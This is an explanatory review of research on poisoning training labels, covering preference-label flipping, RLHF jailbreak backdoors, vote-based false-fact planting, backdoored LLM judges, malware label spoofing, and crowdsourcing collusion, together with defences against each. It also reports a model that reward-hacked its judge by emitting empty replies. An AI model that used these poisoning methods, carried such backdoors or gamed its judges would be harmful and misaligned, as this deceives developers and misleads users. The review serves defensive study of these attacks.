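| Measure | No swaps | Random swaps | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs where the reward model scored the longer reply higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Average length of the language model's replies, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
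| Harmful replies | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The reward model changed only modestly, but the language model's replies became 36% longer. Reinforcement learning can magnify a small bias in the scores because it repeatedly adjusts the language model towards replies that score well. The reward model's accuracy at telling safe replies from harmful ones fell by only one percentage point, so an accuracy check would probably not have revealed the attack. Without the step that protects safety, replies were even longer, at 116 tokens, but the share of harmful ones rose to 16.7%.

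RankPoison also made replies longer with LLaMA-13B and with a second dataset. It had little effect on OPT-6.7B and failed on LLaMA-7B when the attacker swapped only 1% of the labels. The smallest share that worked was 3%, or about 10,000 swaps. In a project with ten thousand contractors, about 300 would have to take part, and each would need to receive suitable pairs. The attack also assumes that the attacker can see the whole dataset.

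In another test, Wang and colleagues tried to lengthen replies only to questions that begin with a common question word, the trigger. The reward model learned this distinction well. The share of pairs in which it scored the longer reply higher rose from 32.9% to 64.8% on questions with the trigger, but only from 43.6% to 44.3% on other questions. The language model's replies grew from 65 to 81 tokens with the trigger, but also from 62 to 71 tokens without it. A developer who tested only the reward model would not have predicted this second increase.

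Kusaka and colleagues repeated the lengthening attack with DPO on Phi-3.5-mini and on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. With 5% of the labels swapped, replies were on average 25% to 44% longer on one dataset and 55% to 163% longer on another. The 163% figure, for the 13B model, is imprecise, with a standard error of 55 percentage points.

They also showed that RankPoison uses more swaps than necessary. If a reward model relies on fixed features, any two sets of swaps that change the sum of the feature differences equally will produce the same reward model, so the attacker can look for the smallest set. This reduced the number of swaps by 8% to 30%. Replies still became longer, though in one case the increase fell from 55% to 27%. The reduction in swaps was greatest on the largest dataset, where the labels far outnumbered the features and the attacker had more sets to choose from. There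 was no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs.

Yang and colleagues tried to make DPO produce one particular policy. The attacker looks for a set of preference labels to swap so that training settles at this target. No known efficient algorithm solves every case of this problem, so they developed two approximate methods and tested them on preference pairs from Reddit. In a test with 50 pairs, both methods found exactly the seven swaps needed. The policy trained on the swapped labels was about 19 times as far from the policy trained on correct labels as from the target.

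That success is less impressive because Yang and colleagues chose the seven swaps first and built the target from them. An attacker who starts from a desired behaviour may find that no set of swaps produces it. Yang and colleagues' largest test on real data had 401 pairs and ten swaps, and all their policies were log-linear. In ordinary language models, a swap's effect changes during training, so an attacker cannot add up the effects beforehand.

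### Attacks that also supply prompts or replies

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) gave the attacker control of some prompts as well as their labels. The attacker tried to plant a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. When 0.5% of the preference data was corrupted, the reward model scored the harmful reply higher in most test pairs with the trigger, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs. The final language model generally did not acquire the backdoor until about 5% of the data was corrupted.

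The attacker has less influence in the second stage, reinforcement learning, because the language model writes the replies and the reward model scores them. A corrupted reward model can reinforce harmful replies only if the language model sometimes produces them. The attack worked with 3% of the labels corrupted when reinforcement learning lasted twice as long or the attacker concentrated on a single topic. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the same prompts appeared in both stages, so a real attacker might need to corrupt more than 5%.

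An attacker who can also write the replies has much more control. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues added preference pairs to two public datasets, with replies that mention a chosen company, group or organisation favourably or unfavourably. A language model wrote these replies to resemble the originals. The added pairs amounted to 1% of the larger dataset and 4.6% of the smaller one.

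On the smaller dataset, a clean reward model scored the attacker's reply above the original preferred reply 22% of the time. After the attack, it did so 88% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%. Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter language model in three rounds. In each round, the language model wrote 32 replies to every prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest.

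The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, subject and sentiment. The researchers counted it as a success if the wanted mentions increased over the rounds and reached at least 10% of replies. In ten of the 12 favourable cases, at least 95% of replies contained the wanted mention. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they appeared in at most 3% of replies. The strongest attacks would also be the easiest to notice, since users would soon complain about a chatbot that praised the same soft drink in almost every answer.

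Baumgärtner and colleagues also put the attacker's replies into the ordinary fine-tuning data, so these results cannot be attributed to preference labels alone. The language model had already learned to produce some of those replies before the reward model scored anything. The attack always succeeded when more than 5.3% of the language model's initial samples contained the mention the attacker wanted.

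### False facts and insecure code from ordinary users' votes

Unlike annotators and dataset publishers, ordinary users have no special position in the training process. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what such a user could do with only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. The risk might seem small because the user cannot write the model's replies and many other people are also voting.

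The attacker gets around the first restriction by putting the false statement in the prompt. The prompt asks the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, and the attacker then upvotes the false answer when it appears and downvotes the true one. The model needs to give each answer some of the time, because the attacker can't upvote a false answer that never appears, and an upvote can hardly make an answer more likely if the model always gives it already. In separate tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two open models with seven billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

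The main experiments trained Zephyr with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from votes on single replies instead of comparisons. Its loss for one vote is

1 − σ(fβ[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − z]),

where f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point. Changing the vote changes the sign of f, so training makes the reply more likely instead of less, or the reverse.

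Hillel and colleagues usually trained on 2,000 examples, of which 10% came from the attacker and the rest from a public preference dataset. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions that left out the instruction to choose at random. For invented animals, Zephyr chose the false description on 5% of questions before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure reached 65% when the attacker's prompts also included a question like those in the test. To find an upper limit, the researchers put false answers directly into the training data, as an insider could, and the figure reached 97%.

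False financial news was easier to plant, partly because Zephyr already chose the false claims 34% of the time before the attack. After the attack, it chose them 80.7% of the time. In the third experiment, the votes favoured code that skips a security check when it connects to a financial website. The model then chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same in all these experiments, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the attacks.

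The false facts mostly failed to carry over to open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. When Hillel and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% from the attacker, it went back to its original answers about animals and financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. The rate was 93% when an insider put the false answers directly into the data.

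Insecure code did carry over to open-ended answers, appearing in 60% of them after the standard attack with 200 malicious examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it accept a new fact. Both versions of the code would have been familiar to the model, whereas the invented animals were not.

Some of the difference in results between the two kinds of question may, however, come from the training settings. For the open-ended tests, the researchers trained for three passes through the data instead of one, but at a fifth of the learning rate, because the model might otherwise have collapsed. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the open-ended answers, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in every case they checked.

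The attack was also much weaker with DPO. On the data about invented animals, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They call this comparable to KTO, but KTO produced 51% to 65% on the same multiple-choice task. The DPO result suggests that the weakness isn't unique to KTO, but not that it is equally serious in both methods.

An attacker's votes may influence a model even when millions of other users also vote. In the financial-news experiment, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a success rate of 73% on multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious votes matters more than their share, probably because ordinary votes concern other subjects and do not contradict the malicious ones. This fits the theory of corrupted labels, in which an attacker gains by concentrating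 errors in one place, such as on an invented animal that hardly anyone else will vote on.

One person could cast two hundred votes in little more than three hours, at a minute each. But the researchers diluted the votes by a factor of only 100, and a popular chatbot may collect enough feedback to dilute them far more. They also simulated the attack with a script that combined prompts, prepared replies and votes, so nobody has yet shown the whole process working through a real product's interface.

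### Defences against corrupted preferences

Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss, expecting swapped labels to fit worst. This shortened the attacked model's replies from 86 to 77 tokens, still well above the original 63, and raised the share of harmful replies from 9.9% to 12.0%. RankPoison selects pairs whose replies have similar rewards so that its swaps do not stand out, and such a filter probably removes many difficult but correct labels instead.

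Baumgärtner and colleagues had more success with a clean reward model. When it ranked replies from the attacked language model, it rarely selected the replies the attacker wanted until those were the majority. They recommend using separate data sources for the reward model and ordinary fine-tuning, so that an attacker who corrupts one source does not control both stages. DPO has no separate reward model to provide this protection.

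A DPO developer can change the loss instead. Earlier robust losses mainly dealt with random errors or shifts in people's preferences. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed two for deliberate swaps, using the same property as their attack. The size of the change a swap can cause is

sᵢ = β × ‖vᵢ‖,

where vᵢ is the difference between the two replies' features. This size is the same whichever reply the label favours, so the developer can calculate it from data that may already be corrupt.

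The first method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest values of sᵢ before training. If the attacker swapped at most K labels, the remaining swaps can shift the average gradient by at most K × s/(N − K), where N is the original number of pairs and s is the largest remaining value of sᵢ. With 1,000 pairs, K = 50 and s = 0.4, the limit is about 0.021. The second method, Soft-Trim-K, keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Neither method requires identifying the corrupted labels.

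Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K on 160,000 preference pairs with 30% of the labels swapped. They measured the divergence between each resulting policy and one trained by ordinary DPO on correct labels, so a lower divergence is better. When the attacker swapped the most influential pairs, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K reduced it to 0.064. This is the easiest case for Trim-K, because it removes the same pairs that the attacker chose.

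The improvement was much smaller against their targeted attack from the earlier paper. In that test, they combined the methods with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.130. Adding Trim-K lowered it to 0.118, and adding Soft-Trim-K lowered it to 0.123.

Both methods also discard or downweight correct labels. In tests on three datasets, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker swapped 20% to 30% of the labels, but at lower rates the lost information could do more harm than the attack. Most of the attacks on full language models corrupted 5% of the data or less, so this defence works best against attacks much larger than an outsider is likely to manage. The developer must also choose K without knowing how many labels are wrong. The guarantee fails if K is too low, and training loses more good data if it is too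 high. The guarantee covers only log-linear policies, although Yang and colleagues ran preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones.

### Larger models and deployed products

The experiments that trained full language models used much smaller models than the leading commercial ones.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Share of data corrupted in successful attacks | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
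| Wang and colleagues | Labels | 3% or more | 13 billion parameters |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Labels | 3.5% to 5% | 13 billion |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | About 5% | 13 billion |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Replies and labels | 1% to 4.6% | 11 billion |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | 1% or more | 7 billion |

There is little evidence that size alone protects a model. Rando and Tramèr found that their 7B and 13B models became vulnerable at about the same share of corrupted data. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested two types of attack on 22 widely used models in eight scenarios. Larger models were not always more resistant, and the effect of size varied between model families. The relationship between an attack's effect and the share of poisoned data was log-linear, meaning that it forms a straight line when one of the two is plotted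 on a logarithmic scale.

These small experiments do not establish what would happen to a frontier model. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check that a strong model would follow the instruction to choose at random, and did not train it on the votes. A more capable model's knowledge might be harder to change, or the model might generalise more readily from a few consistent votes. The experiments give no good reason to prefer either prediction.

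It is also unknown how well the filters in deployed products would work against these attacks, because Hillel and colleagues could not test any safeguards that commercial systems may have. A provider could limit the influence of each account, but an attacker could respond by using many accounts, as attackers have done with mass votes on email. The provider could also discard votes on prompts that supply the answer and ask the model to repeat it. That would catch the simplest version of the attack, but a filter that looks for a fixed phrase would not be enough, because Hillel and colleagues found that mixing several differently worded prompts worked at least as well as using one.

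## Experiments in which the labeller is a program

To corrupt human labels on a large scale, an attacker has to bribe many people, impersonate them or open many accounts. If the labeller is a program, the attacker can instead submit an item that the program will mislabel.

A program also repeats its mistakes. Two human annotators may disagree about a borderline file, but a program that can be fooled by one detail will usually mislabel every item that contains it. These wrong labels all push the model in the same direction, as the most harmful deliberately chosen label flips did.

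False labels from programs can have causes other than an outside attacker. Somebody may have tampered with the labelling program, or it may have a bias that its developer doesn't know about. Sometimes a model in training happens to produce replies that the program wrongly rewards, and further training makes those replies more common.

### How a harmless app gets a malware label

Few developers of malware detectors can afford to have experts examine every training file. Many rely on VirusTotal, a service that stores uploaded files and runs each one through more than 70 commercial antivirus engines. They usually label a file as malware if more than a set number of engines flag it.

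This works well against a mistake by one engine, but not against a mistake that many engines share. Engines often recognise malware by its signature, such as a stored fingerprint of a known malicious file. Many engines will therefore flag a harmless app that contains a copy of that file, even if the app never uses it. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025; accepted by *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2026) calls deliberately exploiting this weakness "label spoofing".

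The researchers selected ten malicious files, none larger than 4.5 kilobytes, and added one to each of about 20,000 harmless Android apps. They put the file in a part of the app that common machine learning detectors ignore. The median app grew by about 1.4%.

Lan and colleagues uploaded only 160 of the altered apps to VirusTotal, marked them as research samples and later had them deleted. Engines flagged all 160. As a control, the researchers unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 harmless apps without adding a malicious file, and no engine flagged any of them. The added files must therefore have caused the detections.

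On average, 13 of 62 engines flagged each of the 160 apps. The study's introduction gives a figure of 20, which is closer to the results for two apps that the researchers describe in detail. The difference matters because datasets require different numbers of detections before they label an app as malware. A dataset that required five would probably have accepted nearly all 160 apps as malware, while one that required 20 would have left most of them out.

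For a detector that ignores the added file, the result is the same as a label flip from "harmless" to "malware".

### What spoofed labels do to a malware detector

Lan and colleagues simulated the rest of the attack to avoid polluting public data. They took about 41,000 apps, half of them malware, and used 80% for training. They then relabelled randomly chosen harmless apps as malware.

A detector that keeps raising false alarms is of little use, so the researchers set each one to flag either 0.1% or 1% of harmless apps and measured how much malware it still caught. Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan, in the table, are methods of turning an app into numbers for a classifier.

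| Detector | False alarms allowed | Malware caught, correct labels | 1% of training set spoofed | 10% spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear support vector machine | 0.1% | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 0.1% | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 0.1% | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 0.1% | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
| MalScan, random forest | 0.1% | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |
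| Drebin, linear support vector machine | 1% | 92.4% | 91.4% | 74.6% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 1% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| Drebin, neural network | 1% | 90.3% | 88.3% | 56.6% |

Lan and colleagues say in their introduction that spoofing 1% of the training set can degrade performance by 15% when few false alarms are allowed. The detailed results on this dataset show smaller losses, from 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points at the stricter false-alarm limit and at most 2.0 points at the looser one. Even the largest loss is uncertain, because the neural network's results had a standard deviation of 13.5 points over ten runs.

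Spoofing 10% of the training set did much more damage, but it required mislabelling about one in five of the harmless apps, or roughly 3,300 uploads. An attacker needs fewer uploads when the dataset is smaller. With 800 training apps, eight false labels lowered the neural network's detection rate from 66.8% to 46.4% at the stricter setting, though the results again varied widely. These apps were selected at random, and an attacker who chose them carefully might do more harm.

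An attacker needs far fewer false labels to get one chosen app flagged. Lan and colleagues targeted TikTok by adding slightly altered copies of it to the training data, all labelled as malware. With the detectors set to allow 1% false alarms, five copies, or 0.015% of the training set, were enough to make four of the five flag the real app in every run. The fifth, a neural network, flagged it in 80% of runs. Detection of real malware hardly changed.

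At the stricter setting, five copies had no effect on the support vector machine or the boosted trees, but the two random forests flagged TikTok in 80% to 90% of runs. The boosted trees needed 500 copies before they flagged it every time, and the support vector machine still accepted it after 1,000. The researchers created the copies as lists of features rather than as working apps, and tested only one target.

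They also tested a defence that compares each training example's label with those of its nearest neighbours and removes those whose labels differ. With 100 copies of TikTok in the training data and 1% false alarms allowed, the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of runs against every detector. The copies resemble one another, so each has neighbours with the same false label.

At the stricter setting, the defence stopped the attack on some detectors but made them much worse at detecting malware. The MalScan detector no longer flagged TikTok, but the share of malware it caught fell from 62.6% to about 15%. The defence made the attack on the neural network more successful.

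Lan and colleagues suggest other remedies that they did not test. A detector could examine the parts of an app that it now ignores. Antivirus companies could keep lists of apps with a genuine developer's signature, since adding a file to an app makes its original signature invalid. These lists would stop the false label before it reached the training data, but only if many companies adopted them.

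### Labels that spread from one example to the next

Some developers label only a few examples and let an algorithm label the rest. In weak supervision, people write labelling rules, such as one that labels an email as spam if it contains a certain phrase and a link. An attacker who discovers the rule could write harmless emails that satisfy it. If several rules vote but most look for the same phrase, the vote could mislabel every email that contains it.

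In semi-supervised learning, the model assigns labels in place of the rules. It first learns from a small labelled set, then predicts labels for a much larger unlabelled set and trains on these predictions, called pseudo-labels. Carlini (2021) showed in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that an attacker can exploit this process without supplying any labels.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one particular photograph of a dog as a bird. The attacker takes a bird photograph that is in the labelled set and creates a series of blends between the two pictures:

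blend = (1 − α) × bird + α × dog,

where α rises from 0 to 1. The attacker then posts these pictures online, where the developer collects unlabelled images.

The model soon learns to recognise the labelled bird. The first blend looks almost the same as that bird, so the model labels it "bird" too. Once the model is confident enough, it trains on that label, which makes it more likely to label the next blend "bird". In one training run that Carlini followed, the false label reached the target after about 80 passes through the data.

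Carlini tested the attack on three modern training methods and three image datasets. It worked 67% of the time when the attacker's images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled set and 91% of the time at 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, 0.1% is about 50 images. The poisoned models were as accurate on other images as unpoisoned ones. Most of these figures come from only eight attempts per setting, because training is slow.

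More accurate training methods were easier to attack. In one comparison, the attack worked more than 80% of the time on the three modern methods but rarely on four older methods that reached only about 60% accuracy. When Carlini deliberately trained the modern methods less well, they also became harder to attack. This is probably because more accurate methods make better use of unlabelled images, including those supplied by the attacker.

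Adding correctly labelled images made some methods harder to attack, but not others. Increasing the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images from 40 to 4,000 reduced the attack's success against one method from five attempts in eight to one in eight. Against the most accurate method, the attack worked seven times in eight regardless of the number of labelled images. An attacker who knew none of the labelled images succeeded about half the time, but needed to supply 1% of the unlabelled data.

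Having people label all the images would defeat the purpose of semi-supervised learning. People could still remove odd-looking blends, but Carlini used an image generator to make more natural-looking ones. That attack succeeded in nine of ten trials at a 1% poisoning rate.

One of Carlini's defences groups similar images and removes the largest group. It removed the simple blends, but an attacker could avoid it by shifting the images or changing their colours. His other defence records how the model's guesses change during training. The guess for an ordinary image depends on many other images, while the guess for one of the attacker's images depends mostly on the attacker's other images. For each image, the defence measures how closely the changes in the model's guess match the changes one step earlier for the five most similar images.

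When the attack succeeded, this measure separated all the attacker's images from the ordinary ones. When the attack failed, the defence still found all the attacker's images but also removed 0.1% of the ordinary ones, which did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The developer has to train the model twice, once to identify the suspicious images and once without them. Carlini did not test an attack designed to evade this defence, but expected one to succeed eventually.

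In other work, the attacker has more control or a different aim. *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data* (2020) considers several participants who train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant uses the shared model to label their own examples, so a dishonest one can change the pseudo-labels. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) examines backdoor attacks that use unlabelled images. The attacker cannot attach the desired label to an image that contains the trigger, so the attack depends on which pseudo-label the model gives that image.

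### Language models that reward empty replies

Developers increasingly use language models to label data and judge other models' replies. A judge may score one reply, choose between two or rank a longer list. For *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works on such judges and selected 45 for a review of the judges' security. They found that most earlier surveys mentioned attacks only briefly or not at all. Their review may miss some recent work because they accepted preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations.

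*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness that came to light without an attacker, during the training of a language model by reinforcement learning. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received each question with a correct reference answer and decided whether the model's reply matched the reference. The model received a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no".

During training, the model stopped answering the questions. Its replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and often contained only a stock phrase for introducing a solution. The judge kept accepting these replies, so training kept reinforcing them.

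The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten such replies, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, across five sets of questions. None of the replies contained an answer, so every "yes" from a judge was a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one reply on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
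| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

An average rate of 67% helps explain why training collapsed. A model that solves half its problems would score about 0.5 per question by attempting them, if the judge marked its real answers correctly, but about 0.67 by giving a typical empty reply. Newer models have replaced all these judges, so the table doesn't show how vulnerable current ones are.

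The Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had low false-positive rates and judged well. The 32B and 72B models were easier to fool. The smallest model was the hardest to fool, but its verdicts agreed little with those of GPT-4o or people.

To build a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 labelled replies and added 20,000 opening sentences cut from longer solutions, all labelled "no". A 7B model trained on this data had a false-positive rate that averaged 0.1% and was 2.9% at its highest, and its verdicts still agreed closely with people's. The researchers had kept the ten test replies out of the added examples, so the model must have learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. Training another model against this judge could still produce a different kind of reply that it wrongly accepts.

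Removing the question from the judge's instructions also helped, because the judge then had only the reply and the reference answer to compare. On one set of school mathematics problems, this cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judges also often need to see such questions to assess the answers.

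Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Repeated votes from the same judge can share the same weakness, so they are a poor substitute for independent annotators.

### Judges with a backdoor

An attacker who can influence a judge's training can create a weakness instead of looking for an existing one. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, planted backdoors in judges by corrupting the scored replies used to train them. A judge with this backdoor gives a high score to any reply that contains the trigger.

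The researchers compared attackers with different levels of access. Each attacker corrupted 10% of the training data, using a rare word as the trigger. The weakest could add the trigger to replies, as someone who posts text online might, but could not change the replies' scores. A malicious annotator could also change the scores. The strongest attacker could choose which examples to corrupt, or give the victim a judge that was already corrupted.

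| Attacker's access | Average score before, out of 5 | Average score after | Replies given the top score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Replies and scores | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Replies, scores and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

With full access, corrupting just 1% of the data produced the top score 81.2% of the time. The weakest attacker was much less dangerous than the first row suggests. When the trigger was a writing style or a sentence structure instead of a rare word, this attacker's replies scored slightly lower after the attack. An annotator who could also change the scores raised the average score from 2.38 to 4.62 with a writing style as the trigger, which would be harder to notice than a rare word.

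Tong and colleagues also attacked a model that screens prompts for harmful content. After they corrupted 10% of its training data, it classified 82.9% of harmful prompts as safe, compared with 45.0% before the attack.

Averaging the parameters of two judges removed the backdoor:

merged judge = 0.5 × judge A + 0.5 × judge B.

One of the two judges scored single replies and the other compared pairs. Both contained the backdoor, but merging them still reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 93.8% to zero and the average score from 4.90 to 1.62. Further training on clean data reduced the success rate to 6.25%, and showing the judge five worked examples left it at 75%.

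These experiments measured only the judge's scores, not what happens to a model trained on them. Reinforcement learning can reward the trigger only if the model sometimes produces it, as with the harmful replies in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. A model would seldom write a rare trigger word by chance, but it could easily pick up a writing style that the judge scores highly.

### Whether a judge's hidden preference reaches the student

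A labeller can also have a preference that seems unrelated to its task. In 2025, Cloud and others showed that a student language model could pick up a teacher model's favourite animal by training on number sequences the teacher wrote, even after the researchers had filtered the data. They called this subliminal learning. Two studies from 2026 examined whether it can also happen when the student writes all the text and the teacher only judges it.

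In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B as the student and another as the judge. The student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The researchers then calculated the probability the judge assigned to each sequence, once with an ordinary instruction and once with an instruction to love a certain animal. They labelled the sequence whose probability the animal instruction raised most as preferred, and the sequence at the other extreme as rejected.

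They trained one student on these labels with DPO, which learns directly from preference labels, and a second on the same labels reversed. If the labels carried no preference, the first student should favour the judge's animal more than the second does on about half the test questions. It did so on 82% of questions about cats, 96% about lions and 52% about pandas. The preference therefore passed through the labels for cats and lions.

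A second round of DPO reduced the difference between the two students for all three animals. The difference grew only when the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the student to imitate the chosen sequences.

This way of labelling is unusual, because it selects the sequences that reveal the judge's preference most clearly. Someone who controlled the labelling process might do something similar on purpose. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a more realistic judge, which read two sequences and named the one it preferred. The results for the three animals were 0%, 12% and 34%, so these labels, if anything, pushed the student away from the judge's animal. A judge fine-tuned to love the animal gave mixed results.

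Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested a setting closer to how developers now train models. The student, which had between one and two billion parameters, wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers for each prompt. The judge was the same model with an added preference for one animal, and its score for a list was the logarithm of the probability it gave that list. Training used a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each score with the others for the same prompt:

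advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Lists with a positive advantage become more likely. To separate the animal preference from everything else the student learned, Kim and Choi trained a second student under a judge that preferred a different animal. They did this for 48 combinations of student, animals, type of list and method of giving the judge its preference. They excluded two combinations because too few lists were valid.

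The preference passed to the student in 17 of the remaining 46 combinations, by a test that should give a false positive about one time in twenty. The effects were small. Typically, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the two students. The animals that the students named in ordinary answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi sampled such answers in twelve combinations and found a possible shift in two, which was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

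The lists contained no animal names, but they did carry traces of the preference. Judges gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, the preference showed up as a bias towards larger or smaller values. These traces can affect the student if making such lists more likely also moves it towards the animal. For the first training step, Kim and Choi express this as

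change in preference ∝ Σ d × k,

where the sum covers all the lists. For each list, d is half the difference between the two judges' advantages, and k measures how much more likely the list becomes as the student's preference moves towards the first animal.

The formula also suggests why the judge and the student may need to be the same model. Another model can have the same preference but favour lists that have no such effect on the student. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any combination where the judge came from a different model family, or in 16 tests with larger judges, some of them from the student's own family. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by using a different model as the judge, although the tests might have missed a small effect.

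Kim and Choi also removed the preference from the reward by averaging the scores of the two judges. In the two combinations they tested, the transfer disappeared while the student still learned to write valid lists. To do this, a developer must already know which preference to cancel and have a judge with a contrasting one. Replacing the scores with simple rankings did not stop the transfer.

The researchers then replaced the animals with unwanted traits, such as rudeness or harshness. After 80 training steps, the trait had passed to the student in four of twelve combinations, and the student had moved away from it in two others. The choices implied by the student's probabilities moved towards the judge's trait by at most one percentage point.

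Before this training began, Kim and Choi measured the correlation between d and k on a sample of the student's lists. The three combinations with the weakest correlation showed no transfer, and the other nine at first moved in the predicted direction. Two of those nine later reversed, so the check predicted the early part of training better than the end. The check also covers only traits the developer has thought to test.

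## Experiments with dishonest groups of human labellers

Attackers who want to corrupt many human labels need accomplices or extra accounts. They also have to get past the checks developers use for crowdsourcing, in which an online platform offers small paid tasks to a large pool of workers.

### How developers check crowdsourced labels

The simplest check is to have several workers label each item and aggregate their answers into one label by majority vote. Developers also mix in gold questions, whose answers they already know. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings of one platform, Figure Eight. Workers started with a quiz of ten gold questions, then received pages that each had nine ordinary tasks and one gold question. They had to get at least 70% of the gold questions right.

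A majority vote gives careless workers as much influence as careful ones. The Dawid–Skene method (1979) estimates how reliable each worker is and weights the votes accordingly, without needing any of the correct answers. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the version for questions with two possible answers.

Suppose workers have to decide whether photographs show trucks. The method can start by treating the majority vote on each photograph as correct. It then calculates two rates for every worker: how often they answered "truck" when the photograph supposedly showed one, and how often they answered "no truck" when it supposedly didn't. It uses these rates, and the overall share of trucks, to recalculate the probability that each photograph shows a truck. The new probabilities give better estimates of the workers' reliability, which give better probabilities,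 so the method repeats the two steps until the numbers barely change.

Suppose half of all photographs show trucks. Two workers who are each right 60% of the time answer "truck", and a third who is right 95% of the time answers "no truck". Each "truck" vote multiplies the odds of a truck by 0.6/0.4, so the two together multiply them by 2.25. The "no truck" vote multiplies the odds against a truck by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The probability of "no truck" is therefore 19/21.25, or 89%, even though the majority answered "truck".

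The same arithmetic makes the method hard to corrupt by simple lying. If a worker is right only 10% of the time, a vote for "truck" from that worker counts as nine-to-one evidence against a truck. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) measured the benefit in a simulation with twelve annotators, two of whom were adversaries who were wrong more often than right. With three labels per item, majority voting recovered 81.2% of the correct labels and Dawid–Skene 88.2%. Replacing the adversaries with two mediocre annotators raised majority voting's figure by 4.2 percentage points, to 85.4%, and Dawid–Skene's by only 0.5, to 88.7%.

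Newer methods may work better when many labels are bad. In a test on a real dataset, *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) replaced every label from up to half of the annotators with a random one. Its models did worse than Dawid–Skene when few annotators were affected and better when many were. The study calls these annotators adversarial, although random answers resemble carelessness more than sabotage.

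### How many colluders it takes to win a vote

Suppose five workers label each item, there are two possible labels, and honest workers are always right. A share p of the pool colludes and always gives the wrong answer. If the platform assigns workers at random, an item comes out wrong when at least three of its five workers are colluders. The probability of this is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

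When 1,000 items receive five labels each and 10% of the labels are false, a majority vote gets about nine items (0.9%) wrong if items are assigned to labellers at random. If colluders can choose their items, the vote gets 166 wrong, because they can put exactly three false labels on each target, the fewest that make a majority.

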